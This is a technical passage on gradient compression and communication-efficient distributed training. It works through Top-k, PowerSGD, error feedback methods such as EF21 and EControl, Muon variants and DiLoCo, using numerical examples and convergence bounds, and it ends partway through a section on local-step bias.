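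Top-k and Rand-k both have the contraction factor k/d, provided Rand-k's output is not scaled up by d/k. For Top-k this is the worst case, which occurs when all entries have the same magnitude. In *On Biased Compression for Distributed Learning*, Beznosikov, Horváth and colleagues (2021) calculated how the two compare in more typical cases. A vector of 10,000 independent Gaussian entries with mean 0 and variance 1 has an expected squared norm of 10,000. On average, Top-5 keeps about 69 of this and Rand-5 keeps 5, so Top-5 keeps about 14 times as much, although both lose more than 99%. The largest 1% of entries in a long Gaussian vector hold about 8.4% of its squared norm.

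Top-k's advantage over Rand-k depends on how unequal the entries are. If the entries are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, Top-1 keeps at most three times as much as Rand-1. For gradients from least-squares and logistic regression, Beznosikov and colleagues found that Top-5 kept three to five times as much as Rand-5.

Top-k must also send the position of each entry it keeps. In a vector of 10,000 entries, a position takes 14 bits on top of the 32 for the value. Even so, Top-k has a lower error than Rand-k at equal message size. Beznosikov and colleagues fitted the error on Gaussian vectors as a function of b, the number of bits sent per entry of the original vector. As a share of the squared norm, the error was about 1 − b/32 for Rand-k and 0.86ᵇ for Top-k. At 8 bits per entry, that is about 75% for Rand-k and 30% for Top-k.

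### Low-rank approximation

The gradient of a weight matrix is itself a matrix, and its rows often resemble one another. A rank-r approximation uses this by replacing a p × q matrix with the product of a p × r matrix and an r × q matrix, so the sender transmits r(p + q) numbers instead of pq. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 4, the message is 512 times smaller.

The example vector can be written as a matrix G with rows (5, −3) and (1, −1), which is too small for any saving but illustrates low-rank approximation. The rows point in nearly the same direction, so the best rank-1 approximation has a squared error of only 0.11. For a p × q matrix, the best rank-r approximation always has a contraction factor of at least r divided by the smaller of p and q. Finding it takes a singular value decomposition, which is slow for large matrices.

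Vogels, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2019), in *PowerSGD*, use a single step of power iteration instead. For rank 1, the calculation starts from some vector w:

1. Compute u = Gw and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute w′ = Gᵀu.
3. Use the matrix uw′ᵀ as the approximation, and w′ as the start for the next gradient.

Starting from w = (1, 0), u points along (5, 1), and the approximation has rows (5, −3.08) and (1, −0.62). Its squared error is 0.15, close to the best possible. Starting from w = (3, 5) is much worse. Gw is then (0, −2), so the approximation reproduces the second row but loses the first, and the squared error is 34. The approximation recovers almost fully at the next step if the gradient stays the same, but it may not recover if the gradient keeps changing.

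A single step can discard the whole matrix for some starting vectors, so no contraction factor holds for every matrix and every starting vector. *From PowerSGD to PowerSGD+* (2025) proves that PowerSGD can fail to converge, even though it stores what compression discarded and adds it to the next gradient. The paper proposes a corrected version with a convergence guarantee.

Both of PowerSGD's products are linear in G, which is a practical advantage. Workers can average their vectors Gw in an ordinary all-reduce, scale the result, and then average their vectors Gᵀu in the same way. This gives exactly the compressed version of the average gradient. Top-k messages are harder to combine because different workers usually send entries from different positions, so the sum has more nonzero entries than any one message. Of the methods Vogels and colleagues evaluated, only PowerSGD was consistently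 faster in wall-clock time than plain SGD with well-optimised communication software.

| Compressor | Bits sent for d entries | Biased? | Guaranteed δ | Squared error on v, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QSGD with s = √d | At most 2.8d + 32 on average | No | 1/2, after halving the output | 6 |
| Scaled sign | d + 32 | Yes | 1/d | 11 |
| Top-k | About k(32 + log₂ d) | Yes | k/d | 2 for k = 2 |
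| Rand-k, multiplied by d/k | 32k, with a shared seed | No | k/d, without the multiplication | 36 for k = 2 |
| PowerSGD, rank r | 32r(p + q) for a p × q matrix | Yes | None | 0.15 for r = 1, starting from (1, 0) |

### Whole model or layer by layer

Most theorems treat the gradient of the whole model as one vector, but most software compresses each layer separately. Backpropagation computes the last layer's gradient first, so a worker can send that gradient while it is still computing the others. *On the Discrepancy between the Theoretical Analysis and Practical Implementations* (Dutta, Bergou and colleagues) proves that its error bound for layer-wise compression is never larger than its bound for whole-model compression, because the whole-model bound applies the worst layer's error to every layer.

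Compressing each layer separately can either reduce or increase the actual error. If (5, −3) and (1, −1) are the gradients of two layers, separate scales reduce the error of sign compression from 11 to 2, as in the grouped version above. But separate compression increases the error of Top-k in this example. Top-2 on the whole model sends 5 and −3 and has an error of 2, while Top-1 on each layer sends 5 and one of the small entries and has an error of 10. Whole-model Top-k always has the smallest squared error for a given number of entries sent, but it may send nothing for some layers.

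The experiments were also mixed. Dutta and colleagues found that layer-wise compression was clearly better for QSGD. For Top-k, whole-model compression did better on the small image dataset CIFAR-10 at densities of 10% or less, though this advantage disappeared when they added momentum. On ImageNet with the larger network ResNet-50, layer-wise Top-k was 1.25 to 1.63 times as accurate. Layer-wise Top-k has the larger squared error at equal k, so squared error alone isn't enough to predict which compressor trains better.

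### Why engineers choose biased compressors

Unbiased compression needs randomness, which adds a lot of noise at high compression. Rand-5 sends 5 randomly chosen entries out of 10,000 and must multiply them by 2,000 to stay unbiased, so its expected squared error is 1,999 times the squared norm of the gradient. Top-5, which is biased, sends the 5 entries with the largest magnitude, and its squared error on Gaussian entries is about 0.993 times the squared norm.

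The extra noise increases the number of training steps needed. When mini-batch noise already limits progress, the noise term in Karimireddy and colleagues' bound for unbiased compression grows by a factor of 1 + ω. For Rand-k at a density of 1%, this factor is 100, so the run could need up to 100 times as many steps, which would cancel the saving in traffic.

Top-k has no better worst-case guarantee than rand-k, but it usually does better in practice. Ajalloeian and Stich trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, keeping 1% of the gradient entries. Top-k eventually reached about the same training error as uncompressed SGD, but more slowly. Rand-k fell much further behind.

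Averaging over many workers does not remove bias. Suppose 100 workers all hold the gradient v and compress it separately. With QSGD at s = 2, their errors are independent and have mean zero, so averaging cuts the expected squared error from 6 to 0.06. With scaled signs, every worker sends the same wrong vector, so the squared error stays at 11. With Top-2, it stays at 2 for the same reason.

At extreme compression, unbiased methods need a great many workers to match the accuracy of biased ones. On the 10,000 Gaussian entries, the average of unbiased Rand-5 messages is more accurate than Top-5 only with more than about 2,000 workers. The workers must also choose which entries to send independently of each other. If they share one random seed to keep the messages short, they all drop the same entries, and averaging doesn't reduce the error.

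Bias can also send training in the wrong direction, which is worse than leaving an error behind. This happens in three ways.

### When the most common sign is wrong

Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which the loss is x/4 and x is restricted to values between −1 and 1, so the minimum is at −1. The gradient of a random example is +4 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4. Its mean is 1 − 3/4 = +1/4, the true gradient, so SGD moves left on average, toward the minimum. But the mean of the signs is 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2, so signSGD with step size γ moves right on average, and the loss rises by an average of γ/8 per step until x reaches the boundary.

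The expected sign of a random gradient depends only on how often it is positive or negative, while its mean also depends on the size of its values. Averaging the gradients of a few examples before taking the sign makes the sign more likely to be correct. The mean of four gradients is positive unless all four are −1, so its sign is correct with probability 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 68%. Averaging after taking the signs does not help, because the expected average is −1/2 for any number of workers.

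Sending the scale would repair this example, because the scaled sign of a single number is the number itself. With two parameters, a scale is no longer enough. In another of Karimireddy and colleagues' examples, the loss is

f(x) = ⟨a₁, x⟩² + ⟨a₂, x⟩², with, for instance, a₁ = (1.1, −0.9) and a₂ = (−0.9, 1.1).

The gradient from either term is a multiple of a₁ or a₂, so its two entries have opposite signs. Every step based on one term raises one parameter and lowers the other by the same amount, so x₁ + x₂ never changes. Training that starts at (1, 1) therefore can't reach the minimum at (0, 0), whatever the learning rates. Here too a larger batch would help, because the sum of both gradients at (1, 1) points directly away from the minimum and so has the correct signs.

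Batch size also had a large effect in real training. Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on the image dataset CIFAR-100 using either scaled signs or SGD with momentum. The accuracy gap between the two methods was 2.2 points at a batch size of 128, 3.0 at 32 and 36 at 8.

### When noise decides which entries are large

The previous section's bound for noisy gradients limits the squared bias of Top-k, applied to a mini-batch gradient with noise variance σ², to at most (1 − k/d)(‖∇f‖² + σ²). The σ² term is absolute bias and puts the error floor at (d/k − 1)σ², which is 99σ² when k/d is 1%.

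A small example shows where the bias comes from. Suppose three equally likely batches have the gradients (2, 0), (−1, 1.5) and (−1, −1.5). Their mean is (0, 0), so the parameters are at a stationary point. Top-1 keeps the 2 from the first batch but drops both −1s, because the other entry in those batches has a larger magnitude. The compressed gradients are (2, 0), (0, 1.5) and (0, −1.5). Their mean is (2/3, 0), so SGD moves away from the stationary point.

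Rand-k doesn't have this problem. It chooses positions regardless of their values, so its average output is k/d times the true gradient, with or without noise.

The effect of gradient noise on Top-k depends on the noise's distribution. If a noise vector and its negative are equally likely, the Top-k errors cancel at a stationary point and the absolute bias disappears there. This probably explains why Ajalloeian and Stich saw no additional error floor when they added Gaussian noise to their ten-parameter least-squares problem. Top-k that kept one entry in ten was slower than uncompressed SGD but reached the same accuracy. Gradient noise in a neural network need not be symmetric, so the floor could range from zero at best to 99σ² at worst.

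### When workers discard what they agree on

The third failure needs no noise at all, only workers with different data. Beznosikov and colleagues construct it with three workers, three parameters and Top-1. The workers' losses are

f₁(x) = ⟨a, x⟩² + ‖x‖²/4, f₂(x) = ⟨b, x⟩² + ‖x‖²/4, f₃(x) = ⟨c, x⟩² + ‖x‖²/4,

with a = (−3, 2, 2), b = (2, −3, 2) and c = (2, 2, −3). Each loss has its minimum at zero, and so does their average.

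Let training start at x = (t, t, t) with t > 0. The entries of a add up to 1, so ⟨a, x⟩ = t, and the first worker's gradient is 2ta + x/2. The other two follow in the same way:

| Worker | Gradient | After Top-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (t/2)(−11, 9, 9) | (t/2)(−11, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (t/2)(9, −11, 9) | (t/2)(0, −11, 0) |
| 3 | (t/2)(9, 9, −11) | (t/2)(0, 0, −11) |
| Average | (7t/6)(1, 1, 1) | −(11t/6)(1, 1, 1) |

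For every parameter, two of the three workers have a gradient of 9t/2 and one has −11t/2, so the true average is positive. Top-1 keeps only the −11t/2 entries because they are slightly larger in magnitude, so the compressed average points in exactly the opposite direction to the true one.

The update multiplies x by 1 + 11γ/6. The new point again has three equal entries, so every later step multiplies it by the same factor, and x grows exponentially for any positive learning rate. At γ = 0.05, which is safe for exact gradients here, 100 steps of gradient descent would shrink x to about 0.25% of its initial size, while 100 steps with Top-1 make it more than 6,000 times larger.

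Every worker satisfies the contraction condition. Each message keeps 121/283, or 43%, of its gradient's squared norm, more than the guaranteed third, and a small enough step using it would lower that worker's own loss. The error is small relative to each worker's own gradient, but these gradients largely cancel in the average. The squared bias is 27t² and the average gradient's squared norm is about 4.1t², so m is about 6.6, whereas the guarantees of the previous section need m < 1.

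Sending more entries doesn't always solve the problem. Beznosikov and colleagues extend the example to any k below half the number of parameters, although their construction then needs one worker for every possible choice of k parameters. They also show that training can stall. If three workers have the gradients (1, 4), (−1, −2) and (1, −2), the average is (1/3, 0), but under Top-1 each worker sends only its second entry. These entries, 4, −2 and −2, sum to zero, so the parameters don't move.

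Compressing the average gradient instead of each worker's gradient would prevent the failure in both examples. PowerSGD does this through its all-reduce, but with Top-k the workers would first have to exchange their full gradients, which compression is meant to avoid. The failure is also less likely when workers draw large batches from the same data, because their gradients are then nearly equal.

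Beznosikov and colleagues tested Top-5 with plain SGD on VGG19, dividing CIFAR-10 equally among four simulated workers. Training clearly suffered when the workers discarded the part of each gradient they did not send. It improved when each worker stored that part and added it to its next gradient, a correction known as error feedback.

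## Error feedback, which carries the discarded part forward

With error feedback, each message is still biased, but workers send what it omits later. This restores most of the guarantees that SGD loses under biased compression. The main exception is that when workers have different data, the classic method can circle the minimum forever at a fixed learning rate.

### The algorithm

Each worker i has a stored error eᵢ, a vector that starts at zero. If gᵢ is the worker's mini-batch gradient at the current model x, γ the learning rate and C the compressor, one step of training with n workers is:

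1. Worker i adds its scaled gradient to its stored error: pᵢ = eᵢ + γgᵢ.
2. It sends the compressed message mᵢ = C(pᵢ).
3. It stores what the message left out: eᵢ ← pᵢ − mᵢ.
4. Every worker applies the average message: x ← x − (1/n) Σ mᵢ.

Suppose a single worker uses Top-1 with γ = 1, and its gradient is (5, 2) at every step.

| Step | Stored error | With the new gradient | Message | New stored error |
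|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (5, 2) | (5, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (5, 4) | (5, 0) | (0, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 4) | (5, 6) | (0, 6) | (5, 0) |
| 4 | (5, 0) | (10, 2) | (10, 0) | (0, 2) |

Without error feedback, Top-1 would send (5, 0) every time and the second parameter would never change. With it, the unsent second entry accumulates until it is the larger of the two and the worker sends it. The stored error after step 4 is the same as after step 1, so steps 2 to 4 repeat from then on. The messages sent in those three steps add up to (15, 6), which is three times the gradient.

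The method costs memory, because each replica has to hold a stored error as large as the gradient.

### Why it works

Let ē be the average of the workers' stored errors, and consider x̃ = x − ē, the model minus the stored error. Write m̄ and ḡ for the average message and the average gradient. One step subtracts m̄ from both x and ē, so it cancels:

x̃ₜ₊₁ = (xₜ − m̄ₜ) − (ēₜ + γḡₜ − m̄ₜ) = x̃ₜ − γḡₜ

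The compressor no longer appears in the equation, so x̃ moves by uncompressed gradients. *The Convergence of Sparsified Gradient Methods* (Alistarh, Hoefler and colleagues, 2018) bases its proof for Top-k on this identity. In the table above, a model that starts at (0, 0) is at (−20, −6) after four steps. Subtracting the stored error (0, 2) gives (−20, −8), the point four uncompressed steps would have reached.

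The identity also implies that, over a whole run, the messages add up to γ times the sum of the gradients, minus the error still stored at the end. If the stored error stays bounded, its share of the total shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. Error feedback therefore removes the drift that gradient noise caused under Top-1 in the previous section.

The remaining difference from uncompressed SGD is that the workers compute their gradients at x, while the uncompressed updates move x̃. If the loss is L-smooth, the gradients at these two points differ by at most L‖ē‖, so the argument requires a bound on the stored error.

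The contraction factor δ provides one. Let G² be an upper bound on the expected squared length of a worker's gradient, let r = √(1 − δ), and let sₜ be the root-mean-square length of the stored error. Compression leaves at most a fraction r of its input's length, so

sₜ₊₁ ≤ r(sₜ + γG).

Because s starts at zero, it can never exceed the value at which the two sides are equal. That value is γGr/(1 − r), which is at most 2γG√(1 − δ)/δ.

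For Top-k at a density of 1%, the limit is about 200 times the length γG of one full step. This limit is a worst case. In the example above, where δ is 1/2, the limit is 13 but the stored error never exceeds 5. Most importantly, the limit is proportional to the learning rate.

### The rate for smooth non-convex losses

The gradient at x is a biased estimate of the gradient at x̃, with a squared bias of at most L²s². Putting this in place of ζ² in the earlier bound for biased SGD, with m = 0 and γ ≤ 1/L, gives

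average of E‖∇f(x̃)‖² ≤ 2F/(γT) + γLσ² + 4(1 − δ)L²γ²G²/δ²,

where F is the initial loss gap, as before, and σ² is the variance of the averaged gradient. The first two terms are those of uncompressed SGD. Compression appears only in the third, which contains γ² instead of γ. If γ is proportional to 1/√T, the first two terms fall as 1/√T and the third falls as 1/T. There is no error floor. The same holds for the actual model x, up to a factor of two and another term of the third kind.

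The third term can still be large for a long time, since 1/δ² is 10,000 at a density of 1%. Gao, Islamov and Stich (2023), in *EControl*, list a sharper result for the number of steps needed to bring the expected squared gradient down to ε. Up to constant factors, it is

LFσ²/(nε²) + LF(σ + h/√δ)/(√δ ε^(3/2)) + LF/(δε).

Here σ² is the noise variance of a single worker, and h² limits data heterogeneity, meaning that the average of the workers' squared gradient norms exceeds the squared norm of the average gradient by at most h². For small enough ε, the first term dominates. It doesn't contain δ, so compression requires no extra steps to leading order, whereas unbiased Rand-k increases this term.

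How small ε must be depends on the number of workers. With identical data (h = 0), the first term dominates only once ε is below roughly δσ²/n². For δ = 0.01, that is 0.01σ² with one worker but a millionth of σ² with 100. More workers average away more noise, which leaves the compression error larger by comparison. A large run could therefore end before ε is small enough for the guarantee to show a negligible slowdown from compression, although Top-k's error in practice is usually well below the worst case that δ describes.

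### From speech recognition to a general proof

Engineers used error feedback in signal processing long before it reached machine learning, and a patent filed in 1950 describes it for quantised signals. Seide and colleagues brought it to neural networks in 2014 with one-bit SGD, which they used to train speech recognition models. According to Alistarh and colleagues, the method worked well in some settings and diverged in others. Researchers later combined stored errors with sparsification and sent as little as one entry in a thousand without losing accuracy, provided they tuned the training carefully.

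The first convergence proofs came in 2018. Stich and colleagues analysed a single worker with a strongly convex loss. Alistarh and colleagues covered Top-k with many workers, for both convex and non-convex losses. They assumed that averaging the workers' Top-k messages gives nearly the same result as applying Top-k to the average, which is more plausible when the workers have similar data. They also compared stored entries to delayed updates. Top-k sets no maximum delay, so a small entry could remain unsent forever, but an entry that never becomes large enough to send has little effect on the model.

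In 2019, Karimireddy and colleagues extended the single-worker theory to every compressor with a contraction factor, including scaled signs, and to non-convex losses. Variants of the method have since become part of the PyTorch library, and Gao and colleagues note that engineers have used them to train transformers.

### Two workers that never settle

Data heterogeneity changes the picture because the workers' gradients no longer vanish at the minimum of the average loss. They only cancel. Thomsen, Taylor and Dieuleveut (2026), in *A Tight Theory of Error Feedback Algorithms in Distributed Optimization*, show the consequence with two workers and one parameter. With a curvature of 1, the losses are

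f₁(x) = x²/2 − x and f₂(x) = x²/2 + x.

The average loss is x²/2, which has its minimum at x = 0, where the two gradients are −1 and +1. With δ = 0.36, a compressor may change each message by up to 80% of its size. The example uses γ = 0.4 and starts at x = 0.2 with nothing stored.

| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled gradient at x = 0.2 | −0.32 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Message | −0.064 | 0.864 | 0.4 |
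| Stored error | −0.256 | −0.384 | −0.32 |
| Scaled gradient at x = −0.2 | −0.48 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| Message, including the stored error | −0.736 | −0.064 | −0.4 |
| Stored error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first step, the compressor shrinks one message by 80% and enlarges the other by 80%, and the model overshoots the minimum and lands at −0.2. In the second step, the compressor passes both messages on unchanged. This takes the model back to 0.2 and empties the storage, so the same two steps can repeat forever.

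Thomsen and colleagues choose their compressor's outputs to do the most harm that the contraction condition allows, but a similar problem occurs with Top-1, an ordinary compressor. Top-1 would send a single number exactly, so this example uses two parameters. Suppose three workers have the gradients (5, 2), (−5, 0) and (0, −2) at the minimum of their average loss. The second and third workers can send their gradients exactly. The first sends (5, 0), (5, 0), (0, 6), (10, 0) and so on, as in the first table. The sum of the three messages is (0, −2), (0, −2), (−5, 4), (5, −2), and then the last three values repeat. The sum is never (0, 0), so the model can't settle at the minimum while the learning rate stays fixed.

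Gao and colleagues observed the effect in a least-squares problem with five workers, 300 parameters and Top-k at a density of 10%. As they made the workers' data more different, classic error feedback levelled off at higher errors.

### Why a falling learning rate helps

The cycle of the two workers runs between x₀ and −x₀, where

x₀ = γ√(1 − δ)/(2 − γ).

The cycle's width is nearly proportional to the learning rate γ when γ is small. Reducing γ from 0.4 to 0.04 reduces x₀ from 0.2 to about 0.016. The cycle therefore narrows towards zero if the learning rate keeps falling during a run.

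This is why the example doesn't contradict a convergence theorem by Beznosikov and colleagues. They assume that every worker's loss is smooth and strongly convex, and lower the learning rate in proportion to 1/k, where k is the step number. After K steps, the expected loss gap is at most of the order of

A/K² + (N + D/δ)/(μK),

where A depends on the starting point, N on the gradient noise and μ on the curvature. D is the average squared norm of the workers' gradients at the minimum, so it measures the heterogeneity behind the cycle. In the two-worker example, D is 1. The theorem also concerns a weighted average of all the models visited, not the last one, and averaging cancels much of a back-and-forth movement.

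If there is no noise and D is zero, the loss gap shrinks exponentially with a small fixed learning rate. The three workers whose training diverged under Top-1 in the previous section meet both conditions, since their losses share a minimum, so their training converges with error feedback. When a data centre shuffles its training text among the workers, their losses are nearly the same. Heterogeneity matters more when participants train on their own data.

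### EF21 compresses changes instead of gradients

Richtárik, Sokolov and Fatkhullin proposed EF21 in 2021 to deal with different data. Each worker maintains an estimate dᵢ of its own gradient, and the server, which combines the messages, tracks the average estimate. One step is:

1. The server updates the model with the average estimate: x ← x − (γ/n) Σ dᵢ.
2. Worker i computes its gradient at the new model and sends the compressed difference mᵢ = C(∇fᵢ(x) − dᵢ).
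3. Worker and server both correct the estimate: dᵢ ← dᵢ + mᵢ.

If a worker's gradient stays at (5, 2) and its estimate starts at zero, Top-1 first sends (5, 0) and then (0, 2), which makes the estimate exact. Once the three workers with gradients (5, 2), (−5, 0) and (0, −2) have exact estimates, the estimates add up to zero and the model stays at the minimum.

The reason is that a contractive compressor's error is relative to its input. Classic error feedback compresses gradients, which stay large at the minimum when workers have different data. EF21 compresses the difference between the new gradient and the old estimate. In root-mean-square terms, its estimation error satisfies

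new error ≤ √(1 − δ) × (old error + L × length of the model's last step).

As the model settles, its steps shorten and the estimates catch up. It makes no difference whether the gradients themselves approach zero.

For exact gradients and strongly convex losses with the same smoothness L and curvature μ, Thomsen and colleagues derived the learning rate with the best worst-case guarantee for EF21:

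γ = (2/(L + μ)) × (1 − r)/(1 + r), with r = √(1 − δ) as before.

In the two-worker example, this learning rate is 1/9. At that rate, EF21 shrinks a combined measure of the squared gradient and the estimates' squared errors by about 20% per step, even when the compressor's errors are as large as its limits allow. Classic error feedback can cycle between 0.047 and −0.047 at the same learning rate.

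EF21's advantage disappears when all workers share a minimum. Thomsen and colleagues proved that the two methods then have the same optimal learning rate and worst-case convergence rate, for any number of workers. EF21 keeps this rate even without a shared minimum. Their theorems cover only exact gradients. If smoothness and curvature also differ between workers, they have proofs only for linear compressors, where compressing a sum gives the same result as compressing each term and adding the results. For other compressors, they have numerical evidence.

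The shared rate is slow. For L/μ = 100 and δ = 0.01, it guarantees a reduction of only 0.01% per step, compared with 4% for uncompressed gradient descent. Each message is 100 times smaller, but in the worst case training needs about 400 times as many steps, so total traffic rises. On a single machine with exact gradients, plain compression without feedback has a better worst-case rate than either method. The theoretical case for error feedback therefore rests on training with noisy gradients, where the main term of the rate does not depend on δ, and on training with several workers, where plain compression may diverge.

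### Noise, momentum and EControl

EF21 handles noise less well than heterogeneity. Mini-batch gradients change from batch to batch even when the model doesn't, so the differences EF21 compresses don't shrink, and it doesn't store the error from each message to correct later. Gao and colleagues cite an example by Fatkhullin and colleagues in which EF21 fails to converge with small batches. Its known guarantee for noisy gradients requires batches of at least σ²/(δ²ε) examples. The noise term also contains 1/δ³, which is a million at δ = 0.01, and doesn't fall with more workers.

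Fatkhullin and colleagues fixed this in 2023 by adding momentum. In their method, EF21-SGDM, each worker averages its gradients over time, vᵢ ← (1 − a)vᵢ + agᵢ, and then compresses vᵢ − dᵢ. With a = 0.1 and a model that barely moves, the variance of vᵢ is 1/19 of a single gradient's, and a new batch contributes a tenth of its gradient. The estimate dᵢ therefore has to follow a quantity that changes slowly. A version with a second round of averaging, EF21-SGD2M, matches the main term in the convergence rate of uncompressed SGD and needs no limit on heterogeneity.

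EControl, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, combines a gradient estimate with a stored error:

1. Worker i sends mᵢ = C(ηeᵢ + gᵢ − dᵢ).
2. It updates the stored error: eᵢ ← eᵢ + gᵢ − dᵢ − mᵢ.
3. Worker and server update the estimate: dᵢ ← dᵢ + mᵢ.
4. The server updates the model with the average of the new estimates.

The stored error is now the running sum of the differences between each gradient and the estimate that training used in its place. As in classic error feedback, the model minus γ times the average stored error therefore still follows uncompressed gradients. The estimate also absorbs the constant differences between workers, as in EF21. The number η controls how strongly the stored error enters the next message. Gao and colleagues found the method unstable and sensitive to its starting values at η = 1, and their theorems set η proportional to δ.

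The table compares the guarantees they list for reaching an expected squared gradient norm of ε, up to constant factors. L̃ is the root mean square of the workers' smoothness constants.

| Method | Number of steps | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|
| Classic error feedback | LFσ²/(nε²) + LF(σ + h/√δ)/(√δ ε^(3/2)) + LF/(δε) | Heterogeneity limited by h |
| EF21 with mini-batches | L̃Fσ²/(δ³ε²) + L̃F/(δε) | Large batches |
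| EF21-SGD2M | LFσ²/(nε²) + LFσ^(2/3)/(δ^(2/3)ε^(4/3)) + (L̃F + σ√(LF))/(δε) | None |
| EControl | LFσ²/(nε²) + LFσ/(δ²ε^(3/2)) + L̃F/(δε) | None |

EControl's bound does not depend on heterogeneity, but its middle term has a larger factor in front of σ. At δ = 0.01, that factor is 10,000, compared with 10 for classic error feedback. These are upper bounds and may be loose, but they give no reason to replace the classic method when workers have similar data. EControl's advantage over EF21-SGD2M is that it also has guarantees for convex and strongly convex losses.

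The methods differ less in experiments than in the formulas. Gao and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with Top-k at a density of 10%, after assigning half of the data to workers by label. On ResNet-18, EF21, EF21-SGDM and EControl reached similar test accuracy, although EF21 fluctuated more during training. On VGG13, EControl was slightly more accurate than EF21 and considerably more accurate than EF21-SGDM, even though momentum is supposed to correct EF21's weakness. Without noise, the stored error may not help at all. In numerical worst-case searches with exact gradients, Thomsen and colleagues found that the best setting for EControl was η = 0, which turns it into EF21.

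### Error feedback for Muon

Muon users can compress before or after its orthogonalisation step. *Error Feedback for Muon and Friends* (Gruntkowska, Tovmasyan and colleagues, 2025) presents EF21-Muon, which compresses before it. Each worker averages its gradients over time and sends the compressed change, as in EF21-SGDM. The server orthogonalises the average estimate, updates the model and sends back a compressed change in the model, so messages are short in both directions. With mini-batch gradients, the bound on the gradient's size falls as K^(−1/4) after K steps, the same rate as for uncompressed Muon. In tests on NanoGPT, a small language model, compression reduced worker-to-server traffic by up to seven times with no loss of accuracy.

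In *Communication-Efficient Gluon in Federated Learning*, Qian, Gaponov and colleagues (2026) aim to reduce total traffic over a whole run. Gluon generalises Muon by allowing a different geometry for each layer. In their version with error feedback, each worker computes gradients at the current and previous models on the same batch, so that much of the noise cancels in the difference. The worker then adds its stored error to this difference and compresses the sum. Occasionally, all workers send full gradients from a large batch and reset their stored errors to zero. The total traffic needed to reach a gradient of size ε with n workers and d parameters grows as nd/ε², compared with nd/ε³ for EF21-Muon, so halving ε multiplies the traffic by four instead of eight. The method needs two gradients per step and occasional large batches, and it was tested only on logistic regression and a small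 image classifier.

Another approach treats Muon's orthogonalisation as the compressor. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches its main directions, and orthogonalisation makes them all equal. Multiplying the result by the mean of the original singular values gives the counterpart of scaled sign compression. The EF-Muon algorithm in *Muon Does Not Converge on Convex Lipschitz Functions* (2026) stores the difference between the step given by the averaged gradient and the step Muon took, and adds it to the next step.

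Compressing after orthogonalisation undermines the argument for EF21. EF21 works because a short step changes the gradient only slightly, but Muon's output can change a lot even then. If a gradient matrix has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, its orthogonalised version has 1 and 1. If the small entry changes to −0.01, the output changes to 1 and −1. The difference that EF21 compresses can therefore stay large at any learning rate.

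Smirnova and Kravatskiy (2026) proved in *Sign compression for Muon* that training can diverge when EF21 with scaled signs is applied to Muon's output. For every smoothness constant, learning rate and momentum setting, they constructed a smooth loss on 2 × 2 matrices that keeps rising during training. Applying EF21 to the gradient instead restores convergence, with the squared gradient falling as 1/√T.

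Their experiments included training image classifiers and the NanoGPT speedrun, a benchmark for training a small language model quickly. In every test, the best compressed method took signs after orthogonalisation, although it has no convergence proof, and the variants with a proof did worse. On random quadratic losses, the unproven method's steps also kept pointing downhill. The divergence proofs therefore describe losses that may never arise in ordinary training, and at this scale preserving Muon's output before compression mattered more than having a convergence guarantee.

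## Synchronising rarely, with local steps between exchanges

Besides compressing messages to make them shorter, workers can exchange them less often. Taking H local steps between synchronisations cuts the number of exchanges by a factor of H, but it introduces a new bias. After the first local step the workers have different models, so the changes they later average are no longer gradients at one shared point.

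### Local SGD and DiLoCo

In local SGD, every worker starts a round from the same model and takes H steps of SGD on its own data. The workers then average their models. The method is also called federated averaging, after federated learning, in which phones or institutions train a shared model without handing over their data.

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) adapts this to language models. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, use an inner optimiser on each worker and an outer optimiser for the shared model x. One round with n workers is:

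1. Every worker copies x.
2. Worker i takes H steps of AdamW on its own data and arrives at xᵢ.
3. It computes its pseudo-gradient, Δᵢ = x − xᵢ.
4. The workers average their pseudo-gradients in an all-reduce: Δ̄ = (1/n) Σ Δᵢ.
5. The outer optimiser, SGD with Nesterov momentum, treats Δ̄ as a gradient: m ← βm + Δ̄, then x ← x − α(Δ̄ + βm).

With α = 1 and β = 0, the last step averages the workers' models. With one local step of SGD, Δ̄ is the learning rate times the ordinary averaged gradient, and the bias disappears.

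*Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (Shah and Sun, 2026) gives the published outer settings as α = 0.7 and β = 0.9. If the workers send the same pseudo-gradient every round, m grows to 10Δ̄ and the model moves by 7Δ̄ per round, seven times as far as the workers moved on their own. Momentum matters in practice, since Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging and an outer Adam both did worse.

Workers don't share AdamW's running averages. Each worker estimates them from its own data, as *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) points out, so workers can rescale the same gradient differently. A variant called MuLoCo uses Muon as the inner optimiser.

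Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on a model with 150 million parameters, using eight workers and 500 local steps per round. DiLoCo reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data parallelism with the same data and computation, while synchronising 500 times less often. Raising the number of local steps, H, from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by only 2.9%. But they tuned the outer optimiser and left the inner settings unchanged, so the data-parallel baseline, with its eight times larger batch, may not have had the best settings. In a later comparison with tuned baselines, described below, DiLoCo did worse than data parallelism.

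### Why a pseudo-gradient is biased

In an example with two workers and one parameter x, each worker's loss has the form (a/2)(x − c)². The first worker has a = 1 and c = 0, and the second has a = 4 and c = 1. The gradient of the average loss is (x + 4(x − 1))/2, which is zero at the true optimum, x = 0.8.

One SGD step with learning rate γ multiplies a worker's distance from its own minimum c by 1 − γa. After H steps, its pseudo-gradient is therefore

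Δ = (1 − (1 − γa)ᴴ)(x − c).

The true gradient is a(x − c). Both pull the model towards c, but with different strengths. Training settles where the two workers' pulls cancel, which is the average of 0 and 1 weighted by those strengths. For γ = 0.1:

| | Pull of worker 1 | Pull of worker 2 | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 1 local step | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 10 local steps | 0.651 | 0.994 | 0.604 |
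| 100 local steps | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.5 |

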